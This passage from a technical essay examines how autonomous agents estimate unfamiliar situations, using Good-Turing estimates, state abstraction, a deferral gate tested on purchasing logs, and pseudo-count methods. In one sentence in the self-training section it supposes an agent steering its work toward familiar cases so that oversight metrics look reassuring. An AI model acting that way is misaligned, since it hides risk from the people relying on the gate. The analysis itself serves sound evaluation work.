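The width of the bins matters as much as the size of the sample. If someone records the sensor's tilt to a millionth of a degree, practically every window becomes unique, and the Good-Turing figure is 100% for any data set. The similar figures for wearables and hospital admissions are therefore weak evidence that the two have anything in common, since coarser bins for either would have made the figures differ. The PAMAP2 refinements are a more useful guide to practice. Two plausible additions to the description, one with six bins and one with three, multiplied the number of kinds by more than five.

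### What low support does to accuracy

Pal and colleagues connect blind-spot mass to accuracy with the formula

A = (1 − B)·A_sup + B·A_blind

where A is overall accuracy, A_sup is accuracy on situations that reach the threshold, and A_blind is accuracy on the rest. They call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling". It is the law of total probability, and it would be just as true if one divided the invoices into those that arrive on a Tuesday and those that don't.

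Suppose the agent gets 99% of the well-supported cases right in the invoice log, where B = 23.5%. Its overall accuracy is 75.7% if it gets every blind-spot case wrong and 99.2% if it gets them all right. Where its accuracy falls in that range depends on how well the agent generalises, which a count doesn't measure. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise walking may still do so well when the sensor is at an angle that was rare in its training data. Pal and colleagues note that high accuracy can coexist with a large blind-spot mass.

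They also plot a ceiling on accuracy that falls as the threshold τ rises, but it can only fall because of what one assumes about A_blind. The system's accuracy doesn't change when an analyst picks a different threshold. Raising τ only moves cases from the supported part to the blind part, and these cases have more support than the ones already there, so A_blind may well rise.

It is better to measure A_blind, and a log that records whether the agent succeeded is enough for a rough first estimate. The company can check how the agent did the first five times it met each kind of situation. This takes a fair number of cases. The tests of the industry partner's devices had five windows per activity, and even five correct answers out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

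The formula is more informative about a system with a gate, because deferring replaces A_blind with the accuracy of whoever takes over. If a clerk gets 97% of the deferred invoices right, overall accuracy is 98.5%, whatever the agent would have done with them. But the gate improves accuracy only if A_blind is below 97%.

### Batches, changes and a log that leaves things out

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the records and the next case are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Invoices tend to arrive in batches, which violates this assumption. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds, and each batch contains about ten invoices of a single kind. A log of 1,000 invoices then covers about 100 kinds and misses 99% of the distribution. Yet hardly any kind appears only once, because that takes a batch of one, so the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, is only about 1%. Pananjady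 and colleagues prove that the error in examples like this doesn't go away with more data if the number of kinds is large enough. The PAMAP2 windows have the same problem. Each lasts five seconds and starts two and a half seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows share half their data, and a person who is walking in one is usually still walking in the next.

The WingIt correction leaves out a stretch of the log around each record and checks whether the same kind of record occurs anywhere else. If the stretch is longer than a batch, WingIt correctly counts nearly every invoice in the example as new. The drawback is a smaller effective sample. The error depends roughly on the number of records divided by the length over which they influence one another, so 1,000 invoices in batches of ten give about as accurate an estimate as 100 independent ones.

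No such correction exists for a change that does not yet appear in the log. If a new tax rule alters every invoice from 1 January, the cases seen only once in December can't be used to predict it. The estimate covers only rare cases of the kind of business the company already does.

If the log holds only the invoices that the agent handled itself, and the gate sent the unusual ones to a clerk, the log will also be missing one-offs and the estimate will be too low. To avoid this, the company has to log every case that arrives. For a related reason, it's safer to estimate blind-spot mass for situations than for pairs of situation and action. Suppliers determine which situations arise, but the agent chooses the actions, so any change in its policy changes how often each pair occurs.

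Systems that learn from their own output are even harder to assess. Avestimehr and colleagues model an AI system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check, and retrains on them. Early successes can make the system produce more of the same, and if nothing ties it to its original distribution, some valid results may never appear. Its latest batch then contains few one-offs because the system has narrowed its search, even though much remains undiscovered. Good-Turing estimation applied to that batch measures only the variety of current output. An agent that learns to steer its work towards familiar cases would produce a reassuringly low estimate for the same reason.

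### Harmless and dangerous novelties

A supplier's new logo and a fraudster's new bank details can both have a count of zero, though only the second is dangerous. Blind-spot mass adds such cases together without distinguishing them, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* emphasises that results about missing mass apply only to the total. The rule of three still gives a bound for a particular kind of case that somebody has thought of in advance. If that kind never occurred in 1,000 records, it probably makes up less than 0.3% of cases.

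Separating dangerous novelties from harmless ones requires a second label for what went wrong. Suppose that 3 of the 60 one-off invoices led to a wrong payment. Removing one record at a time, as before, gives a probability of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, that the next case is both new and mishandled. Li, Hays and colleagues build this distinction into their method for testing AI systems before release. It requires one function that detects whether a session contains a failure and another that checks whether the failure differs from all earlier ones. They bound the probability that a session contains a new failure. This excludes harmless novelties but includes new failures in familiar situations, which a count of situations would miss.

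They also deal with developers who check the figure repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks good enough. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, as unlimited retries at a gate do. They imagine a gambler who bets that the probability of a new kind of failure has fallen below some level u. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(u − X), where X is 1 if the session contains a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. While the true probability is u or more, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is at most 5%. If it does, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability has fallen below u, however often they checked the figure.

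With λ fixed at 1 from the first session, ruling out a 1% chance of a new failure takes 302 sessions without one, almost the same as the rule of three. The actual method is somewhat slower because it divides the money among many bet sizes and starting points. It does this because the chance of a new failure starts high and falls as testing uncovers failures. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions, it still gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound meant for a single check.

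Even a tight bound on new failures doesn't distinguish trivial ones from disastrous ones. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each situation's probability by a weight for how serious an error there would be. In their illustration, falls have a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. This works for situations somebody has already named. A situation nobody has met has no weight until somebody assigns one, and the plug-in estimate gives it a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, however serious an error there would be.

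## What counts as the same situation?

An agent can safely count two cases as the same situation if every action open to it would lead to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, in both. Designers rarely know whether this is true, so they choose a description, and the agent counts all the cases that fit it as the same situation. The count depends on how detailed the description is. For example, the same log can contain 600 cases that match a payment under a broad description but only 2 under a detailed one.

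### One payment, three counts

In the invoice log, clearing an invoice slightly above the order amount failed in 180 of 600 attempts. Suppose these invoices exceeded the order for two reasons. In 400 cases the supplier had added a delivery charge, which the company usually owes, and 12 of those payments needed correcting. In the other 200 the supplier had raised the unit price, and 168 needed correcting.

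Suppose an invoice with a delivery charge arrives from a supplier who has sent two such invoices before. The agent cleared both without trouble. The table summarizes the log's records under three descriptions of the situation, using the margin of 1.36/√N from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Description | Payments on record | Failure rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the order | 600 | 30% | ±5.5 points |
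| Above the order, delivery charge | 400 | 3% | ±6.8 points |
| Above the order, delivery charge, this supplier | 2 | 0% | ±96 points |

The broadest description gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate of 30% is wrong for every invoice in the log, since the true rates are near 3% for some and 84% for others. More records would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. The most detailed description puts the invoice in exactly the right category but leaves almost no evidence for estimating that category's rate.

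A description that is too broad can also make the agent choose the wrong action. Clerks held 360 of the overpriced invoices, and 342 of those cases ended well. Suppose 60 of the held invoices had delivery charges and 54 of those ended well, while the other 300 had higher unit prices and 288 of those ended well. Holding ended well more often than clearing overall (95% against 70%), but clearing ended well more often for delivery charges (97% against 90%). An agent that counts the two kinds together will hold every delivery charge, however long its log becomes.

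*Approximation error* comes from grouping unlike cases together, and *estimation error* comes from having too few records. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys earlier work that treats the trade-off between them as statistical model selection. One method uses the Bayesian Information Criterion, which justifies extra detail only if it improves the fit to the data by more than a penalty. With 600 payments, each additional failure rate must improve the log-likelihood by more than ½ ln 600, or about 3.2. Splitting the payments by reason adds one rate and improves the log-likelihood by 225. Splitting the delivery charges among 200 suppliers adds 199 rates, for a penalty of about 640, but could improve the log-likelihood by at most 54, even if the supplier's name predicted every failure perfectly.

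This criterion doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. One fraudulent supplier among 200 would hardly affect the fit, so applying the criterion would group that supplier with the rest. A designer who knows that changed bank details are a sign of fraud should include them in the description regardless of the criterion.

### When merging is harmless

Researchers call the merging of detailed situations into broader ones *state abstraction*. A function φ assigns each detailed situation s to a broader one, φ(s). The classic condition for losing nothing is *bisimulation*. It allows s₁ and s₂ to share a broader situation only if, for every action a and every broader situation that could come next,

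R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and P(φ(s′) | s₁,a) = P(φ(s′) | s₂,a)

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that for two situations to count as the same, each action must bring the same immediate reward in both and the same chance of reaching each group of situations. The exact situations that follow may differ within a group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where the description needs the location and dirtiness of each dish but can leave out the wallpaper.

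Bisimulation covers every action because the agent has to choose between them. A gate that checks a single action only needs situations to match for that action. An invoice's currency may not affect what happens when the agent holds it, but may matter a lot when the agent pays it. The company could then pool its records of held invoices across currencies while keeping separate payment records for each currency.

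It might seem enough that the merged situations have the same best action. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five grounds for merging, and this is the weakest of them. An agent that plans or learns with situations merged on this ground can end up with a worse policy. If the merged situations also agree on the long-run value of every action under the best policy, a standard learning method called Q-learning still finds the best policy. An invented log of disputed invoices shows what can go wrong when only the best action is the same:

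| | Ended well when held | Ended well when cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Minor dispute | 20 of 20 (100%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Serious dispute | 126 of 180 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both together | 146 of 200 (73%) | 181 of 200 (91%) |

Holding is the better action for minor disputes and for serious ones, but clearing looks much better when the two kinds are merged. Clerks mostly held the serious disputes, which had poor results, so those results count mainly against holding. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each action has 200 attempts, so a gate with a threshold of 50 attempts would pass either one.

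Exact sameness is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact merging achieves nothing where no two situations are exactly alike, and study the merging of situations that are merely similar. A common version allows rewards to differ by up to η, and the chance of reaching each broader situation to differ by up to η as well. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on how much long-run value the agent can lose by planning with K such broader situations:

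loss ≤ [2η + 2γ(K − 1)η] / (1 − γ)²

The bound is reassuring in principle but nearly useless for a log of realistic size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount γ is 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10. With ten broader situations and η at 1%, the bound is 18.2. With 668 situations, η would have to be below about 0.008% for the bound to fall below 10. Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound, but the formula can't show that a particular merge is safe.

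An agent can't easily establish from its log that two situations are similar enough to merge. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 74,000 records of each to establish that their failure rates are within one percentage point of each other, and with that many records it has no need to merge them. The justification for merging therefore has to come mostly from knowledge of the domain. For wearable sensors, Pal and colleagues recommend rescaling strides to a common pace, so that fast and slow walking fall into one category. This relies on a physical model of how people walk, so it could be justified even with few sensor records.

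### Facts the description leaves out

A *hidden variable* is a fact that affects the outcome but is missing from the description. For example, an order line for a year's rent has twelve equal invoices. If the landlord sends the March invoice twice, the second copy looks just like the April invoice and has the same amount. The agent should pay only one of them, and which one depends on the months it has already paid. If the description includes only the amounts, the agent will count both as the same familiar situation.

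Starre and colleagues recall a known result that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad when the observation leaves out part of the situation. They also show that hidden variables make the margins around a recorded rate unreliable. In their example, two detailed situations, 1 and 2, both look like A to the agent. The agent moves to B with probability 60% from situation 1 and 40% from situation 2, and otherwise moves to C. B always leads back to situation 1, and C to situation 2.

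Suppose the agent starts in situation 1. The chance that its second departure from A leads to B is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. But if the first departure led to B, the agent is back in situation 1 and the chance is 60%. The recorded outcomes from A are therefore correlated, although they would be independent if the agent could tell the two situations apart. The usual proofs rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independence, so they no longer apply.

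Starre and colleagues repair them with an inequality for weakly dependent sequences. This inequality needs roughly four times as many records as the standard one for the same margin. They use it to extend R-MAX's guarantee to merged situations, with an extra loss that depends on how much those situations differ. More data doesn't remove this loss.

The rate the agent learns is also an average over the hidden cases, weighted by how often it met each one. Clearing overpriced invoices fails 30% of the time when delivery charges outnumber price increases by two to one. If the proportions reverse, the rate rises to 57%, even though neither kind of invoice has become riskier.

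Adding a case's earlier steps to the description can reveal some of what is hidden. *Promoting Simple Agents* (2026) compares methods of predicting the next step in business logs. On real logs, a neural network that read a case's full history was 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of network limited to four steps. But on synthetic data, the network with the full history did much worse.

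The more history an agent uses to define a situation, the fewer past cases it has to count for each one. *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs* (2026) lists 11,909 distinct paths among the 251,734 cases in the ICPM purchasing records. That is an average of 21 cases per path, even though the paths record only the order of the steps and leave out the supplier, the amount and everything else.

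One compromise is to count the same records at several levels of detail. *A Framework for Streaming Event-Log Prediction in Business Processes* (2024) does this by combining the votes of several predictors, including three that use sequences of different lengths. A gate could use the most detailed description that has enough records. But a broader description's count is evidence about the new case only if the differences it ignores don't matter to the outcome, so for a high-stakes action it may be better to defer than to rely on that count.

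### A real purchasing log at three levels of detail

Pal and Bhattacharya used the full purchasing log to measure the downside of describing situations in more detail. Their simplest description was the latest activity, such as "Record Invoice Receipt". They then added the type of item and a flag that shows whether invoice checks depend on the goods receipt. Their most detailed description also included the amount of money, grouped into five bands, and whether a person or an automated system had carried out the latest activity. They treated the next activity as the action.

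For each description, they calculated blind-spot mass for situations and for situation-action pairs. Blind-spot mass is the share of cases below the support threshold.

| Description | Situations | Pairs | Situations below 1,000 | Pairs below 200 | Pairs below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| + item type, receipt flag | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
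| + amount, person or system | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.5% |

At a threshold of 1,000, the extra detail raises pair-level blind-spot mass from 3.2% to 12.5%. The paper's abstract also describes a rise from 1.65% to 12.5%, but that rise comes entirely from increasing the threshold from 50 to 1,000, since both figures use the most detailed description.

As with the wearable sensors, some increase was almost guaranteed. Pal and Bhattacharya suggest that splitting situations along irrelevant lines might reduce blind-spot mass, but with their plug-in estimate it can't, because splitting only lowers the count in each category. Irrelevant detail therefore makes the figure too high. The table shows how many records each refinement moves into categories with too few examples, but not whether the refinement separates cases that need different treatment.

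Even the most detailed of the three descriptions may leave out an important distinction. The official description of the dataset, *BPI Challenge 2019*, defines four ways of matching invoices, using two flags and the item type. The first flag shows whether the invoice check depends on the goods receipt, and the second shows whether the company needs a goods receipt at all. Pal and Bhattacharya use only the first flag, which is "false" both for orders where an invoice may arrive early but stays blocked until the goods come and for orders that need no goods receipt. Unless the item type separates the two, an agent will count both as the same situation when an invoice arrives, though it should wait in the first case and may pay in the second. Their description also omits earlier steps, including whether the goods have already arrived.

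### The gate and its test

Pal and Bhattacharya's gate sends a decision to a person if the situation has too few recorded cases, the entropy of the next action is too high, or too much money is typically at stake. It scores the money as w(s) = log(1 + V(s)) / log(1 + V_max), where V(s) is the average amount in the situation and V_max is the largest such average. With their limit of 0.6, if the most expensive situation averages €1 million, this test lets the agent act alone in situations that average up to about €4,000. If a new kind of order averaging €100 million enters the log, the €4,000 rises to about €63,000, so the agent may handle larger sums alone without any new evidence that it handles them well. A fixed limit in euros would avoid this.

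To test the gate, Pal and Bhattacharya sorted the cases by completion date, built a simulated agent from the first 201,387 (about 80%), and tested it on the remaining 50,347. When the gate let the agent act, it chose the action that had most often come next in that situation in the earlier cases. The choice counted as correct if it matched the log. The predicted accuracy was how often the chosen action had followed that situation in the earlier cases, averaged over the agent's decisions.

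The table gives results for a threshold of 50 cases and a value limit of 0.6. A case is "without an unsupervised mismatch" if every choice the agent made alone matched the log. This assumes that people got all the escalated steps right.

| Entropy limit | Predicted step accuracy | Realised step accuracy | Cases without an unsupervised mismatch | Cases with no escalation or mismatch | Human decisions per case |
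|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

At a limit of 2 bits, 42.3% of the test cases stayed inside the gate from start to finish, but only 16.1% did so with every choice matching the log. In the other 26.2%, the agent would have departed from past practice at least once without asking anyone.

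A small change in the entropy limit can greatly change how many cases fall entirely inside the gate. In the full log, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits increases the share of decisions inside the gate from 53.3% to 72.2%, and the share of cases entirely inside it from 7.1% to 49.6%. The reason is 33 situations with entropies between these limits, mostly around creating an order, receiving goods and receiving an invoice. They account for 13.4% of the test decisions, but 69.1% of the test cases pass through at least one of them.

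The results also show roughly when more autonomy saves money. Moving from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 76 human decisions per 100 cases and adds six cases with an unsupervised mismatch, so it saves about 13 decisions for each extra mismatch case. At €5 a decision, the change saves money only if such a case costs the company less than about €63. Moving from 2 to 2.25 bits saves about eight decisions per extra case, which lowers the limit to about €41.

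### Action share did the predicting

Across the whole range of entropy limits, the predicted and realised accuracies differed by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 4 at most. But the prediction uses only the action share. In the made-up invoice log, the company cleared all three foreign-currency invoices, so the same method would predict 100% accuracy on the next one. The close match shows that staff in the later period mostly behaved as staff had in the earlier one, not that accuracy rises with the number of recorded cases.

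A test of depth would compare situations with similar action shares but different counts. Predictions should be more scattered where counts are low, since a share based on 50 cases has a typical error of about 7 points, compared with less than 2 for 1,000 cases. Pal and Bhattacharya report accuracy by entropy limit but not by count.

A count threshold of 50 can affect at most about 1.1% of decisions, because only that share of the full log comes from situations with fewer than 200 recorded cases. At an entropy limit of 2 bits, the gate sends 27.8% of decisions to a person, so the entropy and value conditions must account for nearly all of them. The situations with the highest entropy have plenty of records. One of them, a change of approval for certain high-value orders, has 1,379 cases and an entropy of 3.07 bits, which makes it about as unpredictable as a choice among eight equally likely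 actions.

The gate also counts situations, although Pal and Bhattacharya argue that support for pairs of situation and action determines where an agent may act. The entropy limit indirectly gives some protection against acting on rarely recorded pairs. If the entropy is at most 2 bits, the most common action has a share of at least 2⁻², or 25%. With 50 recorded cases, the agent may therefore act on as few as 13 records of the action it takes. Requiring 50 records of the pair would be stricter, though probably not by much in a log this large, because many of the rare pairs are unusual actions in familiar situations. An agent that always copies the most common action would never choose them.

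A lack of records can't explain most of the agent's mismatches either. At 2 bits, it departed from the log in 36% of the decisions it made alone, nearly all of them in situations with hundreds or thousands of records. Either staff act unpredictably in these situations, or their choices depend on facts that the description leaves out. Other research suggests that missing facts play a part. In *An empirical comparison of deep-neural-network architectures for next activity prediction*, Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on a 10% sample of the same purchasing data. The networks used each case's earlier steps and other recorded details, and the better versions predicted the next step with about 79% accuracy. The two results are only roughly comparable, because Weinzierl and colleagues kept only steps carried out by people and split the cases at random, which makes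 prediction easier than it would be for a later period. But their networks had to predict every step, while Pal and Bhattacharya's agent could pass the hardest ones to a person.

The realised accuracies were also nearly 4 points lower than predicted at all three limits in the table. A change in the process or in the mix of cases is a more likely cause than small samples. The test cases were slightly longer, for instance, averaging 6.5 events compared with 6.3 in the earlier ones. Choosing the most common action from a small sample tends to make its share look too high, but this effect is small in situations with at least 1,000 cases, which account for over 95% of decisions in the full log.

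Another difficulty is that the company did not choose many of the "actions" in the log. Whether the next activity is "Record Goods Receipt" or "Record Invoice Receipt" often depends on whether the supplier's truck or invoice arrives first, and "Vendor creates debit memo" is the vendor's action. An agent that gets these wrong has made a poor forecast rather than a poor decision, so its 36% mismatch rate could overstate how often it would do harm. The rate could also understate harm, because the test counts a match with a clerk's mistaken payment as correct. After a mismatch, the test also puts the agent back on the path that the real case took, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own choice. Measuring how often the agent would have decided well would require picking out the steps that the company controls and checking how each of them turned out.

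## How can an agent count when no two situations are identical?

An agent that works from images, free text or precise measurements can replace the exact count with a pseudo-count, which draws on similar cases in its record. A pseudo-count is useful because it can be well above zero for a case the agent has never met in exactly that form. For the same reason, a gate built on pseudo-counts may let through an entirely new case.

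Exact counts fail here because there are too many possible inputs. Researchers who train agents on old Atari video games often shrink each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows about 10^1593 different pictures. If a company scans the same paper invoice twice, it gets two slightly different files. Every scan therefore has a count of zero when it arrives and one afterwards, however many invoices the company has handled.

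### From probabilities to counts

Bellemare and colleagues derive a count from a *density model*, a program that assigns a probability to every possible input and updates those probabilities as it receives data. Let p be the probability of an input now, and q its probability after the model has seen that input once more. If the model simply kept a tally of N sightings out of n, these would be

p = N/n and q = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

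N and n are unknown, but two equations are enough to find them. Putting N = pn into the second equation gives n = (1 − q)/(q − p), and therefore

N = p(1 − q)/(q − p)

With p = 0.0100 and q = 0.0109, n is about 1,099 and N is about 11. As a check, 11/1,099 is 0.0100 and 12/1,100 is 0.0109.

The formula measures how little one more sighting changes the model. If q were only 0.0101, N would be 99, so a model that learns slowly makes every case look familiar. If the company stops updating the model, q equals p, and every input with a positive probability gets an infinite count.

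Bellemare and colleagues tried the formula on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the whole picture seldom repeats. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was still almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. But it was only a fraction of the true count, which reached 1,285. It also rose slightly during a long stretch in which the chicken stayed at the start, because the pictures of the chicken at the start and at the far side share features. A threshold of 50 real cases therefore can't be reused as a pseudo-count threshold of 50.

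A pseudo-count can be high for a combination of features that has never occurred, because each feature is common on its own. Suppose a log of 1,000 invoices includes 100 from one supplier and 100 that ask for payment to a foreign bank, but none that do both. A simple density model multiplies the two shares, so p for the combination is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. After one such invoice, each share would be 101/1,001, which makes q about 0.01018 and the pseudo-count about 55. A gate with a threshold of 50 would let the agent pay, although this supplier has never asked for payment to a foreign bank. The Atari model is more elaborate, but it also multiplies many separate predictions, one for each pixel given its neighbours. Bellemare and colleagues point out that any density model implies some measure of similarity between situations, but they leave open what that measure is.

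### Neighbours and bins

Another approach is to choose the measure of similarity openly. In *Never Give Up* (2020), an exploration method for games, a neural network turns each observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar observations. The agent keeps past embeddings in a memory and, for each new observation, finds the k nearest. A neighbour at distance d adds

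K = ε / (d²/m² + ε)

to the pseudo-count, where m² is a running average of the squared distances to nearest neighbours and ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.01, an identical case adds 1, a case at a tenth of the usual distance adds 0.5, and one at the usual distance adds only 0.01.

The total measures how crowded the memory is around the new case. It can't exceed k, and it excludes the oldest experience once the memory is full, because old entries are dropped. A worse problem for a gate is that m, the "usual" distance, adapts. If the agent moves into a region where all its neighbours are far away, m grows, and remote cases begin to count as close ones. A fixed distance scale would avoid this. Neighbour counts do help an auditor, who can look up the invoices that made a new one seem familiar. They have been used for caution as well as exploration, in a simulated helicopter task where the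 agent falls back on a baseline policy.

*Hashing* groups observations into bins instead of measuring the distances between them. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) used SimHash in *#Exploration*. It draws k random planes through the space of observations and records which side of each plane an observation falls on. The k results form a code, and the agent counts how often each code has occurred. Each plane separates two observations with a probability proportional to the angle between them. At an angle of 9 degrees that probability is 5%, so the two observations have the same code 44% of the time with 16 planes and 4% of the time with 64. The designer can therefore make the bins narrower by increasing k.

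The count is exact for each bin, but a bin may hold unlike cases, and two nearly identical cases may fall on opposite sides of a plane and be counted separately. SimHash compares only the directions of vectors, so multiplying an invoice's quantities, amounts and tax by ten leaves its code unchanged, unless the designer transforms the figures first.

For images, Tang and colleagues also learned the code with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Different images can get the same code even when the network represents them differently. If a unit of the network has the value 0.6 for one picture and 0.7 for another, the decoder can use the difference, but both values round to 1 in the code. Tang and colleagues therefore added random noise during training, which forces the values further apart. Which bins work best depends on the task. In the game Frostbite,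 the agent scored 5,214 with the learned code and 3,150 with features that people had designed for Atari screens. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 75 with the learned code and 238 with the designed features.

### Random targets and coin flips

A network's errors can also indicate novelty, because networks usually predict better on inputs like those they trained on. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) create a prediction task purely for this purpose. A fixed *target* network with random weights turns each observation into a meaningless list of numbers, and a second network, the *predictor*, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list. The squared difference between their outputs measures novelty. In a test on handwritten digits, they trained the predictor on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of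 that digit they included, the lower the predictor's error on new ones.

A random target removes two unwanted sources of error. The first is noise, which is why an agent can never learn to predict the next frame of a television showing static. The random network always gives the same output for the same input. The second is a target that the predictor cannot represent. A network of the same kind as the random network can in principle reproduce it. The remaining errors come from a lack of similar data, which the method is meant to detect, and from imperfect training.

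The resulting bonus is a distance without units, and no rule determines how fast it should fall with repeated visits. It can also vanish for new situations, because a predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly would make no errors on any input. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer that ordinary training didn't generalise that far in the digit test. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the bonus's gradual disappearance as the predictor adapts among the method's serious drawbacks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus should shrink. The calculation assumes that the targets for different situations are independent, which may not hold for similar ones.

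Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a random target that does yield a count. The method has three steps:

1. Each time the agent meets a situation, it flips d coins and stores the results, written as +1 or −1, as a label for that situation.
2. A network trains to predict the label from the situation. Since the flips are random, the best it can do for a situation that occurred n times is to output the average of its n labels.
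3. The square of such an average is 1/n in expectation, so the mean of the d squared outputs estimates 1/n, and its inverse estimates the count.

After one visit, every average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After 100 visits, the averages are typically around 0.1 in size, and their squares around 0.01. With 20 coins, the estimate of 1/n is typically off by about 30%, and with 200 coins, by about 10%.

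This method is exact if the network can treat each situation separately. A real network generalises, so the estimate depends on which situations it can't separate. Its output tends to be close to zero for a situation far from its training data, as it is for one with a huge count, so very unfamiliar situations look very familiar. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new situation starts with a pseudo-count of about one. The correction depends on the trained network's output being close to zero for new situations. If training has made it cancel the random part for those situations too, they will still look familiar.

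Lobel and colleagues tested accuracy in a small grid world where the agent sees only images but the experimenters know the true counts. The coin-flip estimates closely followed the true counts. Random network distillation gave a much noisier signal, and a density model called PixelCNN gave the same bonus to places visited once and places visited 25 times. This comparison covers only places the agent had visited, but for a gate, the estimates for unvisited places matter more.

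### What the Atari games tested

Much of the early evidence for these methods comes from Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get through rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent used pseudo-counts and learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22.

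The results depended on the density model, but a better model of images didn't always produce a better player. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced the original model with PixelCNN, a more accurate neural network. The new agent reached a higher top score than the original in 52 of 57 games. It averaged 1,356 points in Venture, compared with the original's 82, but 2,514 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 3,706. In the hardest games, the bonus achieved little unless the agent also learned directly from the total rewards of whole games, which lets a rare reward affect the estimated value of earlier actions sooner.

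PixelCNN also violated the formula's assumptions, because its probability for an input sometimes fell after training on that input. This would make the pseudo-count negative, so Ostrovski and colleagues set such changes to zero, which amounts to an infinite count. An exploring agent would only miss one bonus as a result, but a gate that relies on the count would let the agent act. Ostrovski and colleagues also multiplied the model's signal by a factor chosen because it led to good scores, so the resulting counts have no fixed relation to the number of real visits.

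*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared the bonuses by giving each one to the same learning agent and training it on 200 million frames per game. On Montezuma's Revenge, the original pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, matching the newer bonuses. On five of six hard games, no bonus clearly beat an agent that simply took a random action now and then. On easy games, bonuses often lowered the score, and pseudo-counts did so in all but one of those tested. The benchmark left out some of the techniques that had helped Burda and colleagues, so it compares the bonuses alone rather than the complete systems. Still, the results suggest that some of the progress credited to better bonuses came from better learning agents.

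Game scores are weak evidence that a count is right. PixelCNN's counts didn't distinguish one visit from 25 in the grid world, yet PixelCNN improved play in many Atari games. To explore well, an agent only needs a rough ranking that sends it to new places more often than to old ones, and the designer can adjust the size of the bonus until scores improve. If the ranking is wrong about one room, the agent may still find that room later.

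At the clerk's rates used earlier, a false "familiar" that leads to a wrong payment costs as much as 1,000 unnecessary checks. A gate's estimator must therefore give very few false "familiar" verdicts, even if that means many unnecessary checks. A method can have an excellent record in exploration even if no one has measured how often it gives false "familiar" verdicts.

### Counting ideas in a language model

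Recent work applies coin-flip counts to large language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) estimates how often a model has covered similar pairs of prompt and response, and encourages the model to try less familiar responses as it learns from people's preferences. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards a model for unfamiliar lines of reasoning. The paper uses coin flips because density models are awkward to train in batches and there is no theory of how a bonus based on prediction error should shrink.

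Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to tree search in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. Tree search explores alternative next steps in an argument as branches, and favours promising branches with few visits. The usual method counts visits to each wording separately. In one of their examples, a branch that solves an equation by substitution has eight visits. One new branch makes the same substitution in other words, while another takes a different approach. Both new branches have one visit, so the search gives them equal priority. They prove for a simplified setting that if every inferior idea comes in m equivalent wordings, separate counts eventually waste m times as much effort as counts shared across wordings.

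Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a small coin-flip network that takes as input the language model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Using the new counts in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five sets of contest mathematics problems from 27.8% to 32.8% for one model and from 62.1% to 66.5% for another. When they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the counts used at test time, accuracy rose by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The same change gained only about half a point on questions that required looking up documents.

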